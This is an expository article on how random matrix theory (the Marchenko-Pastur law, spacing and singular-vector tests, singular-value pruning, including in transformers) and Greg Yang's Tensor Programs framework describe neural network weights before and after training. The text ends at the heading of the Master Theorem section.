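# Random matrix theory and Tensor Programs as theories of trained neural network weights

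## Weight matrices, their singular values and the random baseline

Random matrix theory is the branch of probability theory that studies matrices with random entries. Its best-known results describe the eigenvalues and singular values of large random matrices. Tensor Programs is a much newer framework, developed by Greg Yang at Microsoft Research, for working out what a very wide neural network computes. Both apply to neural networks because a network stores what it learns in large weight matrices, whose entries are random before training. We can therefore ask what these random matrices look like, how a network containing them behaves, and what training changes.

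Random matrices entered statistics in 1928, when John Wishart studied the covariance matrices of random samples. *The Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* (Meckes, 2020) names two further origins: the work of John von Neumann and his collaborators on numerical methods in the 1940s, and Eugene Wigner's 1955 proposal to model heavy atomic nuclei. Nobody could write down the matrix that governs such a nucleus, so Wigner replaced it with a random one and studied how its eigenvalues typically behave. In 1967, almost forty years after Wishart's work, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur became the first to calculate how the eigenvalues of Wishart's matrices are distributed (*Quantum chaotic systems*, 2026). Their formula is the one that applies to weight matrices.

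### A network as a chain of matrices

A neural network passes an input through a sequence of layers. Write x₀ for the input, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image. Layer l multiplies the vector that reaches it by a weight matrix W_l, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each number in the result:

h_l = W_l x_{l−1},  x_l = φ(h_l)

The entries of h_l are the layer's preactivations and the entries of x_l are its activations. Each entry belongs to one neuron. The width n of a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) is its number of neurons. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each preactivation, but theorists often leave it out for simplicity.

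Training begins from random weights. A loss function L measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

W_l(t+1) = W_l(t) − η ∂L/∂W_l

Here η is the learning rate. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. For a single example the gradient is δ_l x_{l−1}ᵀ, where δ_l is the derivative of the loss with respect to h_l. This is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. The vector δ_l is computed from the next layer's δ_{l+1} by δ_l = φ′(h_l) ⊙ (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1}), where ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. So even the first update to a layer's weights depends on the next layer's weights.

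### Input directions, gains and output directions

The singular value decomposition splits multiplication by a matrix into separate channels. Take a matrix W with N rows and M columns, which turns M inputs into N outputs, and suppose for now that M is no larger than N. Every such matrix factors as W = U diag(s) Vᵀ, which amounts to

W x = s₁ (v₁·x) u₁ + s₂ (v₂·x) u₂ + … + s_M (v_M·x) u_M

The input directions v₁, …, v_M are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions u₁, …, u_M. The layer multiplies the component of x along each v by the matching singular value s and outputs the result along the matching u. Each singular value is thus a gain. For example, an input that points along v₁ comes out s₁ times as long.

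The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the input directions, and its eigenvalues are the squared gains. "Spectrum" can mean either the singular values or their squares. Both hold the same information, but their plots look different, and an edge at 1.5 in a plot of the singular values is at 2.25 in a plot of their squares. If a layer has more inputs than outputs, one works with the transposed matrix, which has the same nonzero singular values. The leftover input directions have gain zero, so the layer discards them.

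### Why a large random matrix has a predictable spectrum

Physicists who model a nucleus with a random matrix are making a guess about nature. For a network at initialization there is no guess. The programmer draws each weight independently from a chosen distribution with mean zero, which is exactly what the theorems assume, so the only error left is that real matrices are finite. (Some schemes do break the assumption. Orthogonal initialization, for instance, makes all the gains equal on purpose.)

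Although its entries are random, a large random matrix has a nearly fixed eigenvalue histogram. Speicher (2020), in *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"*, demonstrates this with symmetric matrices whose entries are coin flips, +1 or −1. The histograms of two 8 × 8 matrices show no clear pattern, but those of two independent 3,000 × 3,000 matrices, rescaled for size, form nearly the same smooth semicircle.

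The average of the k-th powers of a square matrix's eigenvalues equals the trace of the matrix's k-th power divided by its number of rows. We can compute this trace from the entries without finding the eigenvalues. Let W be an N × M matrix whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ²/N. The average eigenvalue of WᵀW is the sum of the squared entries of W divided by M. There are NM squared entries, each σ²/N on average, so the expected value of this average eigenvalue is σ². For a 1,024 × 256 matrix with Gaussian entries, the sum has 262,144 terms, and its random variation is only about 0.3%.

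The average squared eigenvalue of WᵀW shows where the spread comes from. The entries of WᵀW are dot products between columns of W. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the columns, all close to σ². The off-diagonal entries are the overlaps between different columns, each of typical size σ²/√N. Although each overlap shrinks to zero as N grows, WᵀW does not approach σ² times the identity matrix if M grows along with N, so the gains do not all become equal. Each column overlaps with M − 1 others, and the squared overlaps, about σ⁴/N each, add up to roughly σ⁴M/N. The eigenvalues therefore have mean σ² and variance σ⁴M/N, however large the matrix. The averages of higher powers of the eigenvalues involve longer sums of the same kind, and all the averages together determine the whole distribution.

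These sums depend only on the variance of the entries, so the shape of the entries' distribution hardly matters, a property probabilists call universality. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, note that Glorot initialization, a widely used scheme that draws weights from a uniform distribution, gives the same singular value distribution as Gaussian weights.

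Meckes explains that the standard theorems hold with probability one along a growing sequence of matrices, not only on average, so a single large sample should already resemble the limit. This matters because a training run has only one initial matrix per layer. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe random matrix theory as a kind of central limit theorem for matrices. They use the Marchenko-Pastur form because weight matrices are rarely symmetric, which rules out Wigner's semicircle.

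### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Let W have N rows and M columns, with independent entries of mean zero and variance σ²/N, and let q = M/N be the aspect ratio, the shorter side divided by the longer. As N and M grow with q fixed, the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW settle into the density

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2π σ² q λ),  for λ between λ₋ and λ₊

with edges

λ± = σ²(1 ± √q)²

Outside the edges the density is zero. The singular values run from σ(1 − √q) to σ(1 + √q).

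For the random 1,024 by 256 matrix with entry variance 1/1,024, q = 1/4 and σ = 1, so √q = 1/2. The eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25, with mean 1 and the highest density at 0.45, and the singular values run from 0.5 to 1.5. An input chosen without regard to W nearly always keeps about its original length, because it mixes all the directions, but even before training the layer stretches some directions three times as much as others. A gain of 1.5 in a trained matrix of this shape is therefore not, by itself, evidence of learning.

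A square matrix (q = 1) has the widest spread of singular values relative to their average, from 0 to 2σ. Very elongated matrices have almost no spread. As q approaches zero, both edges of the range of squared singular values approach σ², because there are too few columns for their overlaps to add up.

Conventions for the variance differ, so comparing edges requires converting to a common one. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024) lists three natural choices: dividing by the longer side, the shorter side or their geometric mean. Dividing by the longer side, as above, keeps the eigenvalues below 4 for every aspect ratio when σ = 1. Many initialization schemes divide by the number of inputs instead. A layer with 256 inputs and 1,024 outputs then has entry variance 1/256, which corresponds to σ² = 4 in the formula, and its singular values run from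 1 to 3.

The density of eigenvalues alone does not determine how sharp the edges are in a finite matrix, since a handful of stray eigenvalues among thousands would not change it. Further theorems show that the largest eigenvalue also converges to the edge if the fourth moment of the entries is finite. Meckes gives a short argument for the size of the remaining fluctuations in symmetric matrices, and it also applies to the upper edge here. The density falls to zero at the edge like a square root, so the share of eigenvalues within a distance ε of the edge is proportional to ε^(3/2). The largest of M eigenvalues should sit where that share is about 1/M, so ε is of order M^(−2/3). For 256 eigenvalues this is a few hundredths, so an eigenvalue of 3 in the example above could not plausibly be an accident of initialization.

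The law fits real networks before training. Thamm and colleagues built a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each to classify images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. At initialization, the singular values of the 512 × 512 weight matrix between the first and second hidden layers matched the Marchenko-Pastur curve with no fitted parameters. After training, most of the singular values still followed a modified version of the curve, but some larger ones lay outside it. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) starts from the same law at initialization but describes the spectra of trained weights as substantially different, often with a heavy tail.

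The random spectrum is a natural baseline, and Thamm and colleagues use it as a "zero information hypothesis", so that departures from it point to something learned. A random-looking spectrum, however, is weak evidence that a matrix holds no information. They give the example of a "student" network trained to imitate a "teacher" network whose weights are random. A student that succeeds perfectly has learned everything there was to learn, but its weights can still pass every test for randomness.

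### Two ways of letting a network grow

Nearly all results about large networks concern a limit, and two are common. In the infinite-width limit, the width grows while the depth, number of training steps and batch size stay fixed. In the proportional limit, the width, input dimension and number of samples grow together in fixed ratios.

The weights at initialization look the same in both limits, because a matrix between two hidden layers of width n is square at every width and so follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with q = 1. The limits differ in whether the number of examples, P, stays fixed or grows in proportion to n. The activations of one hidden layer on P examples form a matrix X with n rows and P columns, and each entry of XᵀX/n measures how similar the layer's responses to two examples are. If P is fixed as n grows, every entry converges to a fixed value, and so do the eigenvalues.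 If P is always a quarter of n, each entry still converges, but the many small errors together spread the eigenvalues, as the column overlaps did above.

So a theorem from one limit need not hold in the other. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, warn that sending two sizes to infinity one after the other can give a different answer from sending them together. They also point out that a model with unlimited parameters can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, so the infinite-width limit cannot reproduce the way performance improves with model size in practice. The proportional limit keeps that dependence, but Liao (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning*, says the open technical challenges include moving beyond fixed proportions and handling the correlations that even a single gradient step creates between weights.

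### What each theory takes in, and the question across layers

Random matrix theory, in the form used here, gives the spectrum of a matrix from its shape and the statistics of its entries. Tensor Programs starts from a whole computation, written as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each coordinate, and the distribution of the random matrices in it. In the limit of large width, it gives the distribution of each vector's coordinates and the correlations between matching coordinates of different vectors. The frameworks overlap, because Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs III*, rederives the Marchenko-Pastur law by following a random vector through repeated multiplication by W and Wᵀ. The paper's results concern random weights, and Yang says in a footnote that he makes no claim about trained ones.

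A spectrum describes one weight matrix at a time, so it doesn't show how the directions of one layer line up with those of the next. The combined effect of the layers depends on this alignment. Suppose two layers with two neurons each both have gains 1.5 and 0.5, and ignore the nonlinearity between them. If the strong output direction of the lower layer coincides with the strong input direction of the upper layer, the pair has gains 2.25 and 0.25, and it shrinks one direction of the input to a quarter of its size. If the strong output direction coincides with the weak input direction instead, both gains are 0.75 and the pair scales all directions equally.

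Studying each layer's spectrum separately loses little information at initialization, because independent random layers have no preferred alignment and one can calculate the spectrum of their product from the individual spectra. Training removes this independence, since each layer's gradient depends on the weights of the layer above it.

Tensor Programs does follow vectors from layer to layer, so the objection about single matrices does not apply to it. But it describes the population of neurons in a layer, not what any particular neuron does. Simon and colleagues think a theory of deep learning should work this way, describing coarse aggregate statistics and giving up detail for insight. They expect it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the specific computations inside trained networks. That division of labor might be unnecessary if spectra and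 averages over neurons can account for a computation that runs through several layers. Whether they can depends on what training does to the random matrices it starts from.

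## Testing trained weights against the random baseline

Thamm and colleagues compared several properties of trained weight matrices with the predictions of random matrix theory. They trained three fully connected networks and two versions of a small convolutional network, miniAlexNet, to classify CIFAR-10 images. They also used pretrained copies of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, older image classifiers trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. They concluded that most of each matrix is still random after training and contains no relevant information. The claim of randomness has held up fairly well for networks of this kind. But it doesn't imply that the random part contains no relevant information, and later experiments, some by the same group, give reasons to doubt that claim.

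### The bulk and the gaps

The simplest and weakest test compares the histogram of singular values with the Marchenko-Pastur curve. After training, unlike at initialization, nobody knows the variance of whatever part is still random. Thamm and colleagues therefore set the lower edge of the curve at the smallest observed singular value, then adjusted the variance and the upper edge until the curve fit the bulk. A curve with this many adjustable parameters can fit many smooth histograms, including those of nonrandom matrices.

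The gaps between neighboring singular values allow a stricter test, because random matrix theory predicts their distribution with nothing left to fit. Singular values are denser in some parts of the spectrum than in others, so one first has to rescale them. Let F(s) be the expected number of singular values below s, read off a smoothed histogram. Replacing each singular value s_i with ξ_i = F(s_i) stretches the crowded regions and compresses the sparse ones until the average gap is 1 everywhere. Physicists call this unfolding. For a large random matrix, the gaps g between neighboring ξ's closely follow the Wigner surmise:

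P(g) = (π g / 2) exp(−π g² / 4)

Very small gaps are rare under this law, and a 2 × 2 symmetric matrix shows why. If its diagonal entries are a and d and its off-diagonal entry is b, its eigenvalues differ by √((a − d)² + 4b²). The gap is zero only if a = d and b = 0, and both are unlikely to hold at once. Under the surmise, a gap has a 0.8% chance of being smaller than 0.1, compared with 9.5% if the values were scattered independently.

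Thamm and colleagues compared the observed gaps with the surmise using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. At the 5% level, the test rejected the surmise for one of 17 layers, a fully connected layer of AlexNet, which is about the number of rejections expected by chance. They also counted how many unfolded values fall in a window of a given length. For a window of length 10, this count would have a variance of 10 if the values were independent, but the random-matrix formula gives about 0.9. The variances for the trained matrices were close to the formula's values.

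Passing the gap test is limited evidence, partly because the samples are small. A layer with 512 singular values has 511 gaps, and the observed and predicted cumulative distributions must differ by about 0.06 before the test rejects at the 5% level. If a quarter of the gaps followed the law for independent values instead, the expected difference would be only about 0.05, which the test could easily miss.

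### The entries of the singular vectors

Gaps contain no information about directions, so the next test uses the singular vectors. Rotating a matrix of independent Gaussian entries doesn't change its distribution, so each of its singular vectors is equally likely to point in any direction. The m entries of such a vector look like draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, which physicists call the Porter-Thomas distribution. A learned direction might differ, for example by being concentrated on a few neurons.

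Thamm and colleagues tested each vector against this Gaussian and averaged the results over neighboring vectors. In most layers, the vectors with small and intermediate singular values passed and those with the largest failed. Thamm and colleagues did not report the overall share that passed. In a convolutional layer of miniAlexNet, some vectors with small singular values also deviated from the Gaussian, but they gave this result little importance because the matrix has only 300 singular values.

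The same three physicists, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, soon corrected the test in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022). A singular vector has length one, so its entries are not quite independent, and the standard tables for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test don't apply. The physicists instead computed the right reference values from 50,000 random unit vectors. They applied the test to a CIFAR-10 network with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 neurons. In the first hidden layer, the 14.3% of vectors with singular values above 2.3 deviated clearly from the random baseline, and the rest passed the test. The fitted Marchenko-Pastur curve ended at about 2, so both methods gave roughly the same boundary between noise and information.

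The vectors that pass the test fit the Gaussian better than random vectors should. The p-value should average 0.5 for random vectors, but it was higher for the vectors of many small singular values. Staats and colleagues trace this to the learned directions. All singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other, so a few structured ones constrain the rest, and training can therefore affect even vectors that pass. When the researchers added a structured rank-ten matrix to a purely random one, the average p-value rose to 0.71.

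### Deleting singular values

One can test whether a network uses a direction by deleting it and measuring how much accuracy falls. Setting the singular value s_k to zero removes only the term s_k (v_k·x) u_k from the layer's output. Staats and colleagues deleted singular values from the smallest upward. In the second convolutional layer of miniAlexNet, training accuracy held until they had removed about 90% of them. Test accuracy also depended only on the largest singular values, including in AlexNet and VGG19.

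They then repeated the experiment on networks trained on wrong labels. With completely random labels there is no rule to learn, so a network can only memorize the answers. For a miniAlexNet trained this way, accuracy on the memorized images dropped sharply after they removed only 30% of the singular values in that layer. The memorized labels were stored mostly in the intermediate part of the spectrum, where the singular vectors pass the Porter-Thomas test. Vectors that look random can therefore contain learned information.

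When 40% of the labels are wrong, deleting about 90% of the singular values in the hidden layers removes much of what the network memorized and raises test accuracy by up to 2.5%. This failed on networks that had trained long after reaching perfect training accuracy. Staats and colleagues think the rule the network had learned and the memorized labels had by then mixed in the spectrum, so no cutoff could separate them.

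### Choosing a threshold

Deleting singular values step by step and checking the accuracy each time is slow, so it would be useful to find the cutoff from the weights alone. The usual approach treats a trained matrix as a sum, W = W_signal + W_noise, where W_signal has low rank and the entries of W_noise are independent with variance σ²/N, with N again the longer side of the matrix. The singular values of W_noise extend up to σ(1 + √q), so this approach keeps only the singular values of W above that edge.

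In a finite matrix, the largest singular value from noise can land slightly above the edge. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) therefore raises the threshold using the Tracy-Widom distribution, which describes how the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix fluctuates. The change is small. For example, the threshold for the squared singular value of a 1,024 × 256 matrix with σ = 1 rises from 2.25 to about 2.26.

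The signals that survive the cut are also too large, because the noise inflates them. If an observed singular value s lies above the edge, the signal's own singular value θ satisfies

θ² = ½ [ s² − (1 + q)σ² + √( (s² − (1 + q)σ²)² − 4qσ⁴ ) ]

In the same 1,024 × 256 example, an observed value of 2 corresponds to a signal of 1.63. An observed value of 1.55, just outside the bulk, corresponds to a signal of only 0.93, well below the edge at 1.5. Staats and colleagues shrank the large singular values in this way and deleted small ones, which improved test accuracy by up to 6% for networks trained on wrong labels. Networks trained without wrong labels gained little, and VGG19 showed no improvement on its test set.

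All of this requires an estimate of σ, which is commonly obtained in one of two ways. Gaussian broadening smooths the histogram and fits the Marchenko-Pastur curve to it. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) matches the middle of the observed spectrum to the quantiles of the curve. Nishikawa and colleagues compared the two on a fully connected network, a modified LeNet and AlexNet, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They scored the threshold from each method by the estimated squared cosine between the singular vectors it keeps and those of the hidden signal. The choice of method made little difference. LeNet on CIFAR-10 reached 76.3% accuracy after compression with either method, and 76.4% when they used the better-scoring method for each layer.

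Their counts also show that the random share depends on the task. In the fully connected network, 3 to 5% of each layer's singular values exceeded the BEMA threshold on MNIST, but 17 to 22% did on the harder CIFAR-10 images. In AlexNet's largest fully connected layer, however, only 10 or 11 of 4,096 exceeded it on either dataset, about as many as there are classes.

The score tracked test accuracy closely as Nishikawa and colleagues varied the number of singular values kept, with average correlations between 0.85 and 0.93. A common trend along that sequence would be enough to produce such correlations, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The score also assumes the signal-plus-noise model, so it can't test whether the bulk is noise, and the networks were deliberately chosen to have no heavy-tailed spectra. Even if the signal-plus-noise model is right, a threshold misses any signal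 too weak to leave the bulk. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) notes that the singular vectors of such a signal are indistinguishable from random directions in the large-matrix limit.

### Small singular values in transformers

Keeping only the large singular values works less well for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer consists of repeated blocks, each with an attention part and a feedforward part. The attention part has query, key, value and attention-output matrices. The feedforward part has an up-projection matrix, which widens the activations, and a down-projection matrix, which narrows them again. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined these matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B.

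Query, key and value matrices had clear outliers above the Marchenko-Pastur bulk, while attention-output matrices mostly stayed close to the random curve. The surprise was at the other end. Up-projections in all three models had singular values below the lower edge of the bulk, as did Pythia's down-projections and Llama's key and value matrices. (*Addendum basic facts about language models during training*, a LessWrong post, also describes an excess of near-zero singular values in Pythia models, compared with Gaussian matrices of the same shape.)

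Training can make one direction count less relative to the others by shrinking its singular value. Whether the shrunken value stands out from the random ones depends on the shape of the matrix. In a square matrix, the random singular values already reach down to zero, so it doesn't stand out. In BERT's up-projection, where q = 1/4, the random values start at 0.5σ, so a value of 0.2σ would be an outlier.

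To test whether the outliers were related to the data, Staats and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the activations that enter each layer. Its eigenvectors are the directions along which those activations vary independently. For each input direction of the weight matrix, they found the eigenvector that matched it best. In one up-projection of BERT, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in the bulk. With 768 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a best overlap of about 0.12. During Pythia's training, the directions with large singular values began to match the data within the first 1,000 updates, but those with small singular values in the down-projection did so only late in training.

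Deleting singular values gave similar results. Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups, deleted one group from every matrix of a given type in Pythia, and recorded the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity the most, as expected. In the up- and down-projections, though, deleting the smallest tenth raised it more than deleting intermediate groups did.

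Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) made small singular values more important. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, deleting BERT's smallest singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions left its final accuracy about the same. Deleting them after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy. The paper uses this result to reconcile an earlier finding that small singular values are essential, which came from fine-tuned models, with another that removing them can help, which came from models that had not been fine-tuned. The NeurIPS 2025 version reports that the smallest tenth of singular values can be the third most influential group after fine-tuning. It also adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how directions with small gains can carry more information than directions with larger ones.

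These results revise the group's earlier view that small singular values don't contribute to performance, but they support using random matrix theory to find where the weights have learned something. In the NeurIPS version, deleting the singular values that deviate from the theory raises perplexity far more than deleting values from the bulk. A deviation is therefore a good sign of learning, though the absence of one is much harder to interpret.

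### Why a matrix can look random and still matter

Universality makes the gap test useful, because we can apply it without knowing anything about the network, but it also makes the test easy to pass. Suppose a random matrix has singular values between 0.5 and 1.5. Cubing them raises the ratio of the largest to the smallest from 3 to 27, but unfolding undoes any smooth change of this kind, so the matrix passes exactly as before. Replacing all the singular vectors with carefully designed ones would not change the gaps.

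The Porter-Thomas test would detect some of these designs, but it only compares the histogram of a vector's entries with a Gaussian. A direction that matters to the task can also have Gaussian-looking entries, as with the memorized labels or, in the extreme case, a student that perfectly copies a random teacher.

These tests are also limited because they compare a trained matrix with random matrices in general, not with its own initial values. In a wide network, training may change each entry only slightly relative to its initial value, so the trained matrix can still look like a typical random matrix even if the change is highly structured. Subtracting the initial weights, if they were saved, would allow the change to be examined directly.

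In *Randomness and signal propagation in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)*, Tucny, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) infer too much from the match between trained weights and random matrix theory. They trained two networks, each with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, to solve Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. The network for the version with viscosity succeeded and the one for the version without it failed. The successful network's weights matched random matrix theory more closely. The researchers suggest, while calling for deeper analysis, that well-trained weights have little or no "memory" of the problem's mathematical structure. But the successful network returns the right velocity for a given position and time. Training changed only its weights and biases, so they must contain what it learned about the solution, even though the weights' spectra don't reveal it.

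A network can depend on a weight matrix that contains nothing learned. Staats and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with its first two weight matrices frozen at their random initial values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then deleted singular values from those first two layers until 80% of the total was gone. The normal network still reached 50%, but the frozen one fell to the level of random guessing. Its later layers had learned to work with the random layers' outputs, including small details of the signal. Staats and colleagues accept that removing a seemingly random part of a network can still hurt it, so showing that a matrix contains no learned information isn't enough to justify pruning it.

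How much a deletion hurts performance depends on the activations that reach the layer and on how later computation uses the layer's output, neither of which can be read from the weight matrix. *When are the most informative components for inference also the principal components?* (Nadakuditi, 2013) makes a related point about statistics in general. The theorem usually cited for keeping the largest singular values is about approximating a matrix well, which is a different goal from recovering the signal in it.

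The last matrix of a language model, the unembedding, is a good place to measure the difference because no later layer can compensate for a change. It converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu took the part of the hidden state along the 5% of singular directions with the smallest singular values, replaced it with its average value, and compared the effect with that of changes of the same length in random directions. The scores changed less than they did under the random changes, as expected from the small singular values, but the predicted probabilities and the loss changed several times as much on average.

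This happens because a singular value weights all tokens equally, while a prediction depends mostly on the few plausible ones. If p_t is the probability of token t and δ_t is the change in its score, the total squared change in scores is the sum of δ_t² over all tokens. For small changes, the effect on the prediction is approximately half the variance of δ_t, with each token weighted by p_t. If "cup" and "glass" are equally likely and no other word is plausible, raising one score by ε and lowering the other by ε changes the prediction by about ε²/2. Doing the same to two implausible words changes almost nothing. Xu found that the smallest singular directions hold a disproportionate share of the difference between the two leading candidates. A tenth of the documents account for most of the extra loss.

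When compressing a model, choosing which directions to remove by singular value can therefore be worse than choosing at random. Xu removed 5, 10 or 20% of the unembedding's directions without retraining. In all ten models, removing the directions with the smallest singular values increased the loss more than removing random ones. Ranking the same directions by their expected effect on the prediction did better than random removal in every model at 10 and 20%, and in most at 5%. A method that accounts for how much the hidden states vary along each direction did better still in most models. These last two methods need a sample of text as well as the weights.

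## How Tensor Programs follow a wide network

Tensor Programs follows activations from layer to layer, which is not possible from the spectrum of a single matrix alone. It needs only two kinds of operation and a rule for each.

Yang developed the framework when theorists were studying wide networks one architecture at a time. In 1994, Radford Neal had discovered that a random network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as its width grows, meaning its outputs on any fixed set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. Others extended this result to deeper networks, studied how signals travel through random layers, and found that very wide networks can train like linear models. According to Yang, each of these lines of research needed a new paper for every new architecture. He observed that nearly all computations in deep learning consist of matrix multiplications and functions applied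 coordinate by coordinate, so a theorem about every sequence of these two operations would cover all those computations at once.

### The program language

A program starts with some random n × n matrices and some random vectors of length n. Each later line creates a new vector in one of two ways:

- Multiplication takes a matrix W and an existing vector x and forms Wx or Wᵀx.
- A nonlinearity takes existing vectors x, y, … and applies a fixed function φ at each coordinate, so the i-th coordinate of the result is φ(x_i, y_i, …).

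Yang calls this language NETSOR⊤, pronounced "netsert". The layers can have different widths, as long as the ratios between the widths approach fixed nonzero values.

The network's input x₀ has a fixed length, so the program starts from h₁ = W₁x₀, whose coordinates are independent Gaussians. For a network with two hidden layers and a vector v of output weights, the forward and backward passes are

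x₁ = φ(h₁)
h₂ = W₂x₁
x₂ = φ(h₂)
δ₂ = φ′(h₂) ⊙ v
b₁ = W₂ᵀδ₂
δ₁ = φ′(h₁) ⊙ b₁

Up to scalar factors, δ₁ and δ₂ are the loss derivatives that backpropagation computes. A second input adds more lines of the same kind, which reuse the same matrices.

A gradient step changes the matrix itself, and the language has no instruction for that. It doesn't need one. After a step on one example, W₂ becomes W₂ − c δ₂x₁ᵀ/n, where c contains the learning rate and other scalar factors. Multiplying any vector z by the new matrix gives

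(W₂ − c δ₂x₁ᵀ/n) z = W₂z − c θ δ₂,  with θ = (x₁·z)/n

The right side contains only the initial matrix, an earlier vector and the number θ, the average product of matching coordinates of x₁ and z. An extended language, NETSOR⊤+, lets a program compute such averages and use them in later functions. Each further step subtracts another term of the same form, so a whole training run is one long program built on the initial matrices. In *Tensor Programs IVb*, Yang and Littwin (2023) hold the training time constant and let only the width go to infinity.

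How c depends on the width determines whether the update still matters in the infinite-width limit. The maximal update parametrization (μP) scales the initialization and learning rates so that the update matters in every layer.

Most large models are trained with Adam, which rescales each gradient entry separately. Its first step essentially keeps only the signs of the entries, and for a hidden layer the resulting matrix is generally not a sum of a few outer products. Yang and Littwin therefore extended Tensor Programs with an operation that takes vectors x and y and builds a matrix whose (i, j) entry is a function of x_i and y_j.

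### One random variable for each vector

In a wide network, the coordinates of each vector behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution. The rules assign each vector x a random variable Z(x) with that distribution. Coordinates of different vectors at the same neuron can be correlated, and the corresponding Z's have the same correlations.

For an initial vector x, Z(x) follows the distribution that generated x's coordinates. A nonlinearity φ acts directly on the Z's, so Z(φ(x, y)) = φ(Z(x), Z(y)). The average of x's coordinates becomes the fixed number E[Z(x)].

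Multiplication needs more care. Suppose the entries of W are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ²/n. Then Z(Wx) is the sum of a Gaussian part and a correction:

Z(Wx) = G(Wx) + C(Wx)

The Gaussian part is what Wx would look like if x had nothing to do with W. Each coordinate of Wx would then be a sum of n small random terms, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian with mean zero. If the program also multiplies another vector y by W, the two results are correlated:

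Cov(G(Wx), G(Wy)) = σ² E[Z(x) Z(y)]

Gaussian parts from different matrices are independent, and for this purpose W and Wᵀ count as different matrices. That can't be quite right, since they have the same entries, and the correction repairs it:

C(Wx) = σ² Σ_y Z(y) E[∂Z(x)/∂G(Wᵀy)]

The sum runs over the vectors y that the program multiplied by Wᵀ before it computed x. To find the derivative, one writes Z(x) as a function of all the Gaussian variables so far and differentiates. If the program never used Wᵀ, the correction is zero. The same rule applies to products with Wᵀ, with W and Wᵀ swapped.

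The correction points along y because y·(Wx) always equals (Wᵀy)·x. If x depends on Wᵀy, the right side is usually large, so Wx must overlap with y by the same amount. Surprisingly, these overlaps are the only correction needed. Yang notes that certain algorithms for recovering a signal from noisy measurements subtract the same term, called the Onsager correction, at each step.

### Multiplying by a matrix and its transpose

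The simplest program with a correction computes WᵀWx. Let W be square with entry variance 1/n, and let x have independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The first product, u = Wx, has no correction, so Z(u) is a standard Gaussian independent of Z(x). The second product, Wᵀu, has a Gaussian part G with variance E[Z(u)²] = 1. Its correction is Z(x) times the derivative of Z(u) with respect to G(Wx), which is 1 because they are the same variable. Therefore

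Z(WᵀWx) = Z(x) + G

where G is independent of Z(x). The result behaves like x plus fresh noise of equal variance, so its mean square is 2. If we replaced Wᵀ with a new independent matrix, only the noise would remain and the mean square would be 1. The result would also be uncorrelated with x, whereas the true correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

We can check this from the entries. Coordinate i of WᵀWx is

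Σ_j W_ji² x_i + Σ_j Σ_{k≠i} W_ji W_jk x_k

The first sum contains n squares that average 1/n each, so it approaches x_i. The second contains about n² uncorrelated terms with variance 1/n² each, and it approaches a Gaussian with variance 1. At finite width the expected mean square is exactly 2 + 1/n, already 2.001 for n = 1,000.

Backpropagation multiplies by transposed weight matrices. Theorists had often treated these as new independent matrices, which leaves out the correction. Yang shows that this is safe in a randomly initialized network if no weight matrix is the transpose of another and the output weights are independent of everything else, have mean zero and appear nowhere else in the network. In the program above, the correction to W₂ᵀδ₂ is proportional to the average derivative of φ′(h₂) ⊙ v with respect to h₂, which is zero because it contains the mean of v as a factor.

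Without random output weights, the assumption can fail badly. Yang's example is a network that outputs the average of the squares of h₂ = W₂x₁, where every coordinate of x₁ is 1. Up to scaling, its gradient with respect to x₁ is 2W₂ᵀW₂x₁, whose coordinates average 2. Treating W₂ᵀ as independent of W₂ gives an average of 0.

In ordinary networks the correction becomes important once training begins. The first gradient step changes the first layer by an amount that depends on δ₁, and therefore on W₂ᵀδ₂. In the next forward pass, the program multiplies the new x₁ by W₂, so a correction proportional to δ₂ appears. For an increasing φ, such as tanh, and the same input, this correction moves h₂ in the direction that lowers the loss. The rules thus keep track of the way the lower layer has adjusted to the weights above it, which neither layer's spectrum reveals. (If the learning rate scaling makes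 the first layer's change vanish in the limit, this correction vanishes too.)

### The Master Theorem

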